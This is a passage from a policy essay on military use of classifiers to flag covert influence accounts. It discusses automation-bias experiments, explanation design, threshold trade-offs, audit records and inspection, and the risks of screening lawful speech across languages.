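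People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Since the advice would have contradicted their first answer about half the time, they gave way in at most about 46% of disagreements. In the military debate, *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were demonstrably wrong. Rates this far apart probably depend on the task, so a commander should not assume that either rate applies to flags on accounts.

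The chance of changing an answer after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. If so, an analyst who takes a one-day course could become more likely to follow the AI's advice than one with no training.

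But changing an answer is sometimes reasonable. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Someone who knows she is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser, especially an extensively tested one.

In the follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer in 14% of the rounds with advice, and the civilians in 23%. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. In a second, lower set of figures in the paper, cadets switched 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, while civilians switched 11.7% and 11.4% of the time.

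To isolate automation bias, Kahn and colleagues counted how often people switched to wrong advice from the AI in the easier rounds, where they could check the answer against the picture. They conclude that cadets are less prone to this bias than the civilians and that military education may partly explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, so they had more reason to stick to their answers.

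The cadets rated their trust in AI at 0.61 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the civilians rated theirs at 0.59. The two groups still behaved quite differently, which is a good reason not to judge oversight by a questionnaire about trust.

People can also reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Similarly, an analyst in a screening unit could see so many false alarms that she dismisses a real network.

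Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Explanations can't do much about these, since a detector normally produces explanations only for what it flags. The analysts in the earlier example would get 11,780 explanations, but none for the 200 covert accounts the classifier missed.

Better detectors may make the remaining errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors from over-relying on automation when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. They also cite research showing that the best designs make users engage with an output and verify it independently, and that explanations that are simplistic or hard to read can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

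### Who needs the explanation

Some scholars doubt that armed forces should put much weight on explanations. Wood argues that explanations mainly help the engineers who design AI systems and the people who investigate why one went wrong. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, and that in many others the AI is simple enough to be transparent. For opaque systems, he thinks a soldier mostly needs to predict what the system will do, and can learn this by training with it. He compares such systems to animals in combat roles. A dog handler can learn when to rely on the dog without knowing how it recognises a scent.

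Wood also thinks explanations could do harm. If a system counts as safe because it is explainable, commanders may treat explainability as a formality and put less effort into building human-machine teams that work well.

Wood's argument about engineers fits the evidence well. When LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", its developers were the people who could use that information. His argument about users is weaker for influence detection than for weapons. A dog handler learns to predict his dog because he usually finds out whether it was right, but an analyst who confirms Leyla's flag may never find out. Wood also assumes that designers will set military AI to avoid false positives, even if it misses more real targets, and a detector that flags more than five ordinary accounts for every covert one does not meet that assumption.

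In a Lieber Institute post, Sullivan takes nearly the opposite view and calls for explainability to become a priority again. Commanders must make an "honest determination" about whether someone is a lawful target, which he argues is difficult if they do not know the basis for a recommendation. He suspects that interest in explainability has faded because generative AI shifted the focus to development, and because people believe that better models are harder to explain. In his view, the rush to adopt systems that nobody understands will "inexorably lead to catastrophe". He seems to assume that a commander who gets an explanation can use it to assess the output, which the user studies have not established.

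*Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a brief from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, takes a position between these two. It calls explainable AI just another tool, with strengths and weaknesses. Evaluations of early DARPA-funded projects showed that the mental effort of interpreting explanations can hinder users' performance. Mohan concludes that explainability serves no purpose unless users are trained for it, and that designers should start by asking who needs to know what. Like Wood, she worries about box-ticking, but she proposes independent oversight of explainable AI as the remedy.

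An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same flags and error rates, but give only one group explanations. If the group with explanations rejected more of the wrong flags without rejecting more of the correct ones, Sullivan's confidence would be justified. If it opened fewer posts and asked for fewer platform records, that would support Wood's fear of complacency. A third group could get no explanations but learn after each decision whether it was right, which would test Wood's claim that experience is enough. Bezzaoui's results are weak evidence against complacency, since explanations made people agree with the tool less, but she did not measure how carefully they checked.

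No experiment can settle whether a force owes a reason for putting someone on a watch list. Even if explanations did not affect accuracy, Sullivan could argue that a commander should know why he is acting against Leyla. Wood could reply that a well-tested system and a well-trained team are reason enough.

### From volunteers to trained analysts

The participants in these experiments were not doing a military analyst's job. Bezzaoui's volunteers considered two flags, and their mistakes harmed nobody. An analyst with one minute per flag may not have time to read an explanation, so she can end up approving flags without checking them, whatever the display shows. Any benefit measured without that time pressure is likely to be smaller in a busy unit.

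Expert knowledge, by contrast, should make explanations more useful. An explanation that quotes the reused phrases lets the regional analyst recognise the handout and clear Leyla, while a volunteer who has never heard of the mine would learn little from it. Bezzaoui's study may therefore understate how much a good explanation can help a specialist.

The cadets are closer to the military, but they are students who will become junior officers, and only 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey. Their task is also very different, because the shape of a wing or tail in a clear picture can be enough to identify whose aircraft it is, while nothing in Leyla's posts is enough to establish who controls her account.

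*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) examines explanations for fact-checkers, whose work is closer in subject to information operations. However, fact-checkers mainly judge whether claims are true. Highlighting a doubtful sentence helps with that, but it would not have exposed Entorno Diario, whose articles were mostly accurate.

Even among intelligence analysts, results may not carry over from one office to another. A report from the Alan Turing Institute found that analysts handle a model's output in highly specific ways, and that anyone introducing such a model needs to understand their real working environment, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*. A unit would therefore learn most by testing its own staff. It could add accounts whose owners it already knows, including some genuine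 campaigners, to the ordinary queue and see whether analysts who get explanations clear more of the campaigners.

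## The case for transparent automated screening

A unit that tests its analysts in this way still has to decide which accounts they will see. With a million accounts to watch, it has to leave most unread, which is the first reason for automated screening.

1. There is more material than people can read.
2. Some selection therefore happens anyway, whether or not anyone plans it.
3. People can inspect and correct recorded criteria more readily than unrecorded ones.
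4. Armed forces should therefore automate screening in a transparent form, and leave people to decide what follows from a flag.

This four-step version is a reconstruction. Several writers defend parts of it, often with government documents in mind, but none presents all four steps.

The first step has the most support. *Designing AI-Enabled Countermeasures to Cognitive Warfare* (van Diggelen, Aidman et al., 2025), a concept paper by Dutch and Australian defence researchers, says that defenders seem bound to need AI to match the scale and tempo of foreign campaigns. Its example is a stabbing attack in a Sydney shopping centre in April 2024, after which accounts on X falsely named a local student as the killer. He faced online abuse for about 14 hours, and his name drew 72,000 mentions, which would take one person 1,200 hours to read at a minute each. *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information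 Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026) reports that networks linked to China and Russia have used AI since at least 2022 to produce more material at lower cost, and it calls for new technology alongside older countermeasures. US diplomatic cables raise the same problem, since their volume makes human review unsustainable, according to *Public Meeting Highlights Artificial Intelligence (AI) Applications for Modernizing Declassification* (PIDB, 2024), a notice from a government advisory board.

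The number of accounts to screen depends partly on how widely a unit chooses to look. Five analysts who spend ten minutes on each account could read 5,000 accounts in about four weeks without a classifier. A commander should therefore have to justify watching a million accounts before citing that number as a reason to automate screening.

The second step comes from the reconstruction, but it is hard to dispute. Analysts without a classifier search for words they remember, check accounts a colleague mentioned, or read whatever the platform ranks first. Leyla could end up on a list because somebody happened to read an article about the mine, and no file would record that reason.

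The closest support for the third step comes from research on *sensitivity review*, in which officials check government documents for secrets and personal details before releasing them. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis (2019), in *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*, argue that people must be able to identify the steps that led to a classifier's prediction, because departments are legally accountable for what they release. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue more broadly that public decisions are legitimate only if people have a real ability to question them. Both arguments support keeping records, but neither strictly requires a machine, since a commander could write rules for analysts to follow. The classifier's advantage is again that an inspector can rerun it, unlike an analyst's judgment.

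Van Diggelen and colleagues defend the last part of the conclusion, that people should keep control of decisions that affect human values. They qualify this by warning that a person with the final say may still lack control if the machine has examined some people more closely than others before she sees anything.

### What the unit should record

A transparent version needs at least seven records. The list is also a reconstruction, but most of the items have a civilian precedent.

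| Record | What it contains | What it would show about Leyla's flag |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Which campaigns the unit is looking for, where, until when, and what nobody may do with a flag | Whether opponents of the mine were part of the task |
| Criteria and threshold | Each version of the model, its inputs and its threshold, with dates | Which version gave her 0.93 |
| Reason and evidence | The features behind the flag, with the posts and times | The reused phrases, which the regional analyst could recognise |
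| Error rates | Wrong flags and misses for each language and region | How often the model mistakes campaigners in her region for operators |
| Sample of unflagged accounts | Accounts the model passed over and a person then read | Which kinds of covert account escape while hers is flagged |
| Overrides | Each flag that an analyst rejected, and why | Whether someone had already cleared another volunteer because of the handout |
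| Outside inspection | What a person from outside the command examined, and what changed as a result | Whether anyone could have ordered the unit to delete her entry |

If the classifier is a language model, its criteria include the wording of its instructions. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, used a small model to find sentences that US agencies may withhold because they reveal internal deliberation. With a one-line question, the model found 46% of those sentences. When the instructions also set out reasoning steps and five hard examples, it found 80%, but its precision fell from 71% to 54%. An inspector who knew only the model's name and version could not tell which of these two detectors a unit had been running.

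The sample of unflagged accounts is hard to get right. In the earlier example, the classifier passed over 988,220 accounts, of which 200 were covert. If analysts read 1,000 of these at random, which takes about 167 hours at ten minutes each, they have an 82% chance of finding no covert accounts. Reporting that a sample of 1,000 unflagged accounts contained no errors would therefore be accurate but nearly useless. The unit would learn more by sampling heavily just below the threshold, where misses are probably most common, and by adding known covert accounts to see whether the classifier flags them.

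### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the classifier's recall from 90% to 70% and its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1%. Suppose also that the time an analyst needs for each flag falls from fifteen minutes to ten.

| On the million accounts | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 11,780 | 2,398 |
| Covert accounts flagged | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| Ordinary accounts flagged | 9,980 | 998 |
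| Covert accounts missed | 200 | 600 |
| Precision | 15% | 58% |
| Review time | about 1,960 hours | about 400 hours |

Five analysts working 40 hours a week would need almost ten weeks to clear the first list and two weeks to clear the second. With the stricter threshold, military analysts also read the posts of nearly 9,000 fewer people, but the unit misses three times as many covert accounts.

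The original threshold produces 9,382 more flags than the other, of which 400 are covert accounts. Each extra covert account it catches therefore takes nearly four hours of work and puts about 22 more ordinary people under review. That could be justified in the week before an election but not in a quiet month. Which threshold is better depends on how much damage a covert account does and how much harm a wrong flag does. Mathematics alone can't determine this, and an engineer has no special authority on either kind of harm.

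Durham police in England faced a similar choice with a tool that predicts whether an arrested person will reoffend. Scantamburlo and colleagues report that senior officers helped decide how the tool should weigh its two kinds of error before it was built. As a result, it makes roughly two "cautious" errors, which overestimate the risk, for each "dangerous" error, which underestimates it. The original threshold in the example makes about 50 cautious errors for each dangerous one, and the stricter threshold makes fewer than two. A commander who saw only "90% recall" and "70% recall" could easily miss this difference.

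The commander should therefore sign a dated record of the choice, including the figures in the table and a sentence on why he accepted them. If a hostile network is later found among the 600 missed accounts, investigators can ask whether his reasons were sensible given what he knew. Without a signature, the vendor and the unit can blame each other for the setting. Leaving the setting at its default also trades missed operators against wrongly flagged users, but without anyone in the unit having considered that trade.

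As a middle course, the commander could have the analysts review all 2,398 accounts above the stricter threshold and a random 600 of the 9,382 just below it. The sample would add about 100 hours of work. Based on the tests, the analysts should find around 26 covert accounts in it. If they found 100, the commander would know that the stricter threshold misses far more than the tests suggested, and he could sign a new one.

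### Sensitivity review of government records

In sensitivity review, as in account screening, officials have too much to read, a few items matter a great deal, and both kinds of error do harm. McDonald and colleagues built sensitivity classifiers that add up a weight for each term in a document, much as the points table did for accounts, so a reviewer can see which terms contributed most to a prediction. They say researchers still need to find out how such explanations benefit reviewers and which types are most useful.

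McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis later ran a simpler experiment, described in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*. Eight people with a background in politics or international relations each reviewed 60 UK government documents in a laboratory. They reviewed 20 without help, 20 with predictions from an imperfect simulated classifier, and 20 with predictions that were always right. The imperfect classifier caught 60% of the sensitive documents and cleared 80% of the rest. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of those two rates, was therefore 0.70, while tossing a coin would score 0.50.

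| | No predictions | Imperfect predictions | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's balanced accuracy | – | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Reviewers' balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words reviewed per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

The predictions made reviewers faster and much more accurate. But with the imperfect classifier, they did no better than the classifier would have done alone, which is a problem if human review is expected to catch a machine's mistakes. Even when the predictions were perfect, every reviewer rejected some of them, so the reviewers weren't simply copying the classifier. Because an override doesn't prove that the machine was wrong, someone has to check later which overrides were right.

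The reviewers saw predictions and confidence scores but no term weights, so the experiment is decent evidence for automation, though from a small group, and no evidence for transparency.

The best example of such a system in regular use is a civilian one at the US State Department. The department trained a model on past human decisions about whether to declassify secret and confidential cables. The model marks each cable for release, withholding or human review, as GovExec (2023) reported. In a pilot with more than 78,000 cables from 1997, it agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time and cut their work by up to 63%. It had reviewed 450,000 cables by June 2024, according to State Department slides (2024). People still read the uncertain cables, check random samples of the others and watch for new topics.

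The samples have helped reveal a human error at least once. In one check of cables that the model had marked for withholding, described in slides published by the National Academies, human reviewers agreed with the model on only 58.1%, against an expected 85%. The reviewers had misinterpreted the declassification guidance, and agreement recovered after the department reinforced the policy with them. The error could be detected because the expected rate of agreement had been set in advance.

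An influence unit would find this harder to copy. The State Department had years of its own decisions to learn from, and a reviewer who disagrees with the model can read the whole cable, whereas an analyst who reads everything Leyla ever posted may still not know who runs the account. Larooij and Graus put recall ahead of precision because failing to redact a secret can do far more damage than suggesting too many redactions. But wrongly flagging a person is more than a minor inconvenience, so a unit should not simply borrow the low thresholds that suit documents.

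### Statements of reasons from online platforms

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a social media platform that removes a post or suspends an account to give a "clear and specific" statement of its reasons. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) lists what the statement must cover: the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the law or term of service that the content broke, and how to contest the decision. Platforms must also send an anonymised copy to a public database. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), they must report every six months on the error rates of their automated moderation and the linguistic expertise of their moderators.

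A military unit could adopt most of this nearly word for word. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) also describes the database as the first chance for outsiders to track and compare what platforms actually do, although the platforms report the data themselves.

The early results show how little information a statement can contain. Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Platforms cited a breach of their own terms of service in 99.8% of them and claimed that the content was illegal in only 0.2%. The European Commission's form had 33 fields about the content and the decision, but only eight were mandatory in every case. It had no field for how to contest the decision, although Article 17 requires that information. Google Shopping submitted more than half of the statements. X submitted 0.03% and never reported using software to detect content.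 These figures come from the database's first months, before the duty extended to smaller platforms, so practice may have improved since.

An anonymised statement that a post broke the rules doesn't let an outsider judge whether it did. The equivalent in a military unit would be 11,780 files that all read "resembles known network". To avoid this, the unit should require the evidence field in every file to list posts and times, so that an inspector can check the claim.

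The largest difference is that affected users receive reasons under the Act and can then complain, whereas Leyla gets no statement. The inspector has to do for her what millions of platform users can do for themselves, which is a good reason to give him more information than a platform gives the public.

### If opponents learn the criteria

Van Diggelen and colleagues expect any detector to make mistakes because adversaries constantly try to evade it. A written list of criteria would help those adversaries. Suppose the operators of covert accounts obtain the list and change their habits until recall falls from 90% to 45%. The classifier would then flag 900 covert accounts instead of 1,800, but it would still flag 9,980 ordinary ones, because ordinary users have no reason to change. Precision would drop from 15% to 8%, and the unit would spend nearly all its time on innocent people, with hardly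 any reduction in workload. Knowing the criteria would also make decoy campaigns easier to run.

Secrecy probably protects a military classifier better than it protects a platform's classifier. Account operators can learn a platform's rules by testing which accounts get suspended, but they see no change when a military classifier adds them to a watch list. That is a good reason to keep the criteria from the public but not from an inspector with a security clearance, although every additional reader adds some risk.

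The unit can also prefer criteria that are hard to evade. An operator needs only a day to change his posting hours, but he cannot change the date an existing account was opened. If he staggers his accounts' posts, he gives up some of the amplification he built the network for. A classifier that relies on such features loses less of its effectiveness when somebody leaks the list of criteria.

The records need protection. McDonald and colleagues worry that a blackmailer could use a sensitivity classifier to search for damaging secrets. A watch list carries a similar danger. The mine embarrasses Leyla's own government, and a leaked file describing her as a suspected foreign agent could harm her more than the flag did.

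### Inspection without publication

Secrecy also creates the opposite problem, because outsiders cannot correct errors they are not allowed to see. The unit can avoid much of the conflict by deciding separately what an inspector sees and what the public sees.

| Record | Inspector from outside the command | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | Full text | General purpose and forbidden uses |
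| Criteria and threshold | Every version, with the right to submit test accounts | That the unit uses a classifier, and who approves the threshold |
| Reasons and evidence | Any file the inspector chooses | Nothing about individuals |
| Error rates | Test data and results by language and region | Rounded overall figures, after a delay |
| Unflagged sample | The accounts, and how analysts chose them | How many accounts analysts checked |
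| Overrides | Full log | Number of flags and the share that analysts rejected |
| Outside inspection | Earlier findings and the unit's replies | A summary |

The State Department's programme suggests that the right-hand column is realistic. It handles secret cables, yet officials have publicly discussed the number of documents, the agreement rate and the staff time saved. It also shows the limits of published figures. For the same 1997 pilot, FedScoop's *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* quotes an official who put the model's agreement with human reviewers at 97% to 99%, while GovExec's source said around 96%. The difference may be only a matter of definition, but across 78,000 cables, 99% agreement means roughly 800 disagreements and 96% means roughly 3,000. An inspector with the data could resolve the discrepancy in an afternoon, but a reader of the two articles cannot.

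The inspector needs independence as well as access. In the Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, units supplied the data on their own progress. A screening inspector should instead draw his own sample of files from the system. He should report to someone who can order the unit to stop, not only to the commander who approved the threshold.

### Full records and false assurance

A complete file can make a bad decision look sound. Although Leyla is a genuine campaigner, her file could contain a written purpose, a model version, a signed threshold, the reused phrases with their dates, and an analyst's approval. It would look better than most handwritten notes.

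A unit can fill in forms faster than it can investigate accounts, just as analysts can approve flags without reviewing them. The European database already holds millions of statements that follow the form but contain little information. An inspector should therefore look for evidence that the records led to changes, by checking how many flags analysts rejected, how many entries the unit deleted and whether the threshold ever moved. If a year of sampling has changed nothing, either the classifier is unusually good or nobody acts on the samples. The State Department's check of withheld cables did lead to a change, because a low figure prompted a correction.

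Logging can also distort what it measures. McDonald and colleagues note that reviewers may suffer if an audit traces a bias back to them, and call for assurances that nobody will use the logs against reviewers. Suppose a unit reprimands an analyst for rejecting a flag that later proved correct. Her colleagues will reject fewer flags, and the log will then show high agreement between analysts and the classifier. The unit would do better to use override records mainly to test the classifier, and to keep them out of performance reviews unless there are signs of misconduct.

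### Screening lawful speech

At the original threshold, military analysts would read the posts of 9,980 ordinary people, and the software would process those of another 988,020. Most of what these people write is presumably lawful. Van Diggelen and colleagues rate detection as high risk because false positives could label innocent members of vulnerable groups as offenders. They rate intelligence gathering on social media as medium risk because it can invade privacy, especially in private groups. The paper offers these ratings as first impressions to start a discussion, after two workshops with ten experts.

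The paper recommends starting with milder measures, such as slowing the spread of harmful posts and teaching people to recognise manipulation. But a defender can slow a post only after detecting it, so slowing posts carries the same high risk as detection. Education largely avoids that risk.

Van Diggelen and colleagues answer critics by arguing that inaction would be worse because it would leave the population open to manipulation by hostile AI. This may be true of a large campaign during a war. But they call the link between such campaigns and physical harm "indirect and debatable", which makes it hard to know how much intrusion the danger justifies.

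They add that people must accept those who hold this power, for example because an elected government runs the system openly or because users help shape it. This works best when a country protects its own citizens, but Leyla lives abroad and has no vote in the country whose analysts read her posts.

Transparency gives only partial protection. SOCOM's wish list includes access to the profiles of people who try to discredit its messages. A unit could record finding these people as its purpose, version its criteria, measure its errors and flag critics very accurately. The screening would still be wrong, even with all seven records in order. The four-step argument assumes that the unit has a legitimate reason to look at these accounts, and it does not answer the objection that armed forces should not read civilians' posts at all.

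The question is more pressing because the stricter threshold saves about 1,560 hours, enough to review the flags from nearly four more pools of a million accounts. The written limits should therefore cap the size of the pool, set an end date, and require the unit to delete data on unflagged accounts once it has finished sampling them. The unit should need a new signature from outside the command to widen the pool.

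### Languages and contexts

Shenkman and colleagues report that when the pandemic sent content moderators home in 2020 and platforms relied more on software, takedowns rose sharply while the tools correctly detected far less of the questionable content. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so this is weak evidence about the accuracy of a current detector. It is better evidence that removing people from the process can increase both wrongful takedowns and missed content.

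Context remains difficult for automated screening. Many of the 72,000 posts that named the Sydney student tried to debunk the accusation, and his father denied it on X. A classifier that flagged the student's name beside the word "attacker" would also have flagged his father's denial. It could not have relied on established media to settle the facts either, because an Australian television news outlet repeated the false claim.

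A classifier's performance can vary even within one language. Larooij and Graus report that earlier classifiers found 78% of the deliberative sentences in the easiest batch of Clinton White House documents and 60% in the hardest. Performance would probably vary more across accounts in a dozen languages. Suppose 100,000 of the 998,000 ordinary accounts in the example post in Persian, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of them but only 0.55% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is still 1%, but the Persian accounts receive half of the wrong flags despite being a tenth of the ordinary accounts.

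The unit could reveal this with a small test, running the classifier on 500 known ordinary accounts in each language. It would expect about 25 wrong flags among the Persian accounts and three among the others. Finding 500 such accounts may be difficult for a small language, in which case the unit should record the error rate as "unknown".

The unit could refuse to use the classifier in any language where its error rate hasn't been tested. That would protect people like Leyla from an untested model, but operators who learned of the restriction could switch to one of those languages. Analysts who read the language would then have to cover a smaller pool by hand, or the unit could restrict the software to *matching*, which compares new posts with images and videos it already knows. Shenkman and colleagues consider matching well suited to material that circulates repeatedly. Matching depends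 much less on language, but a match shows only that an account shared a known item, and Leyla may have shared it too.
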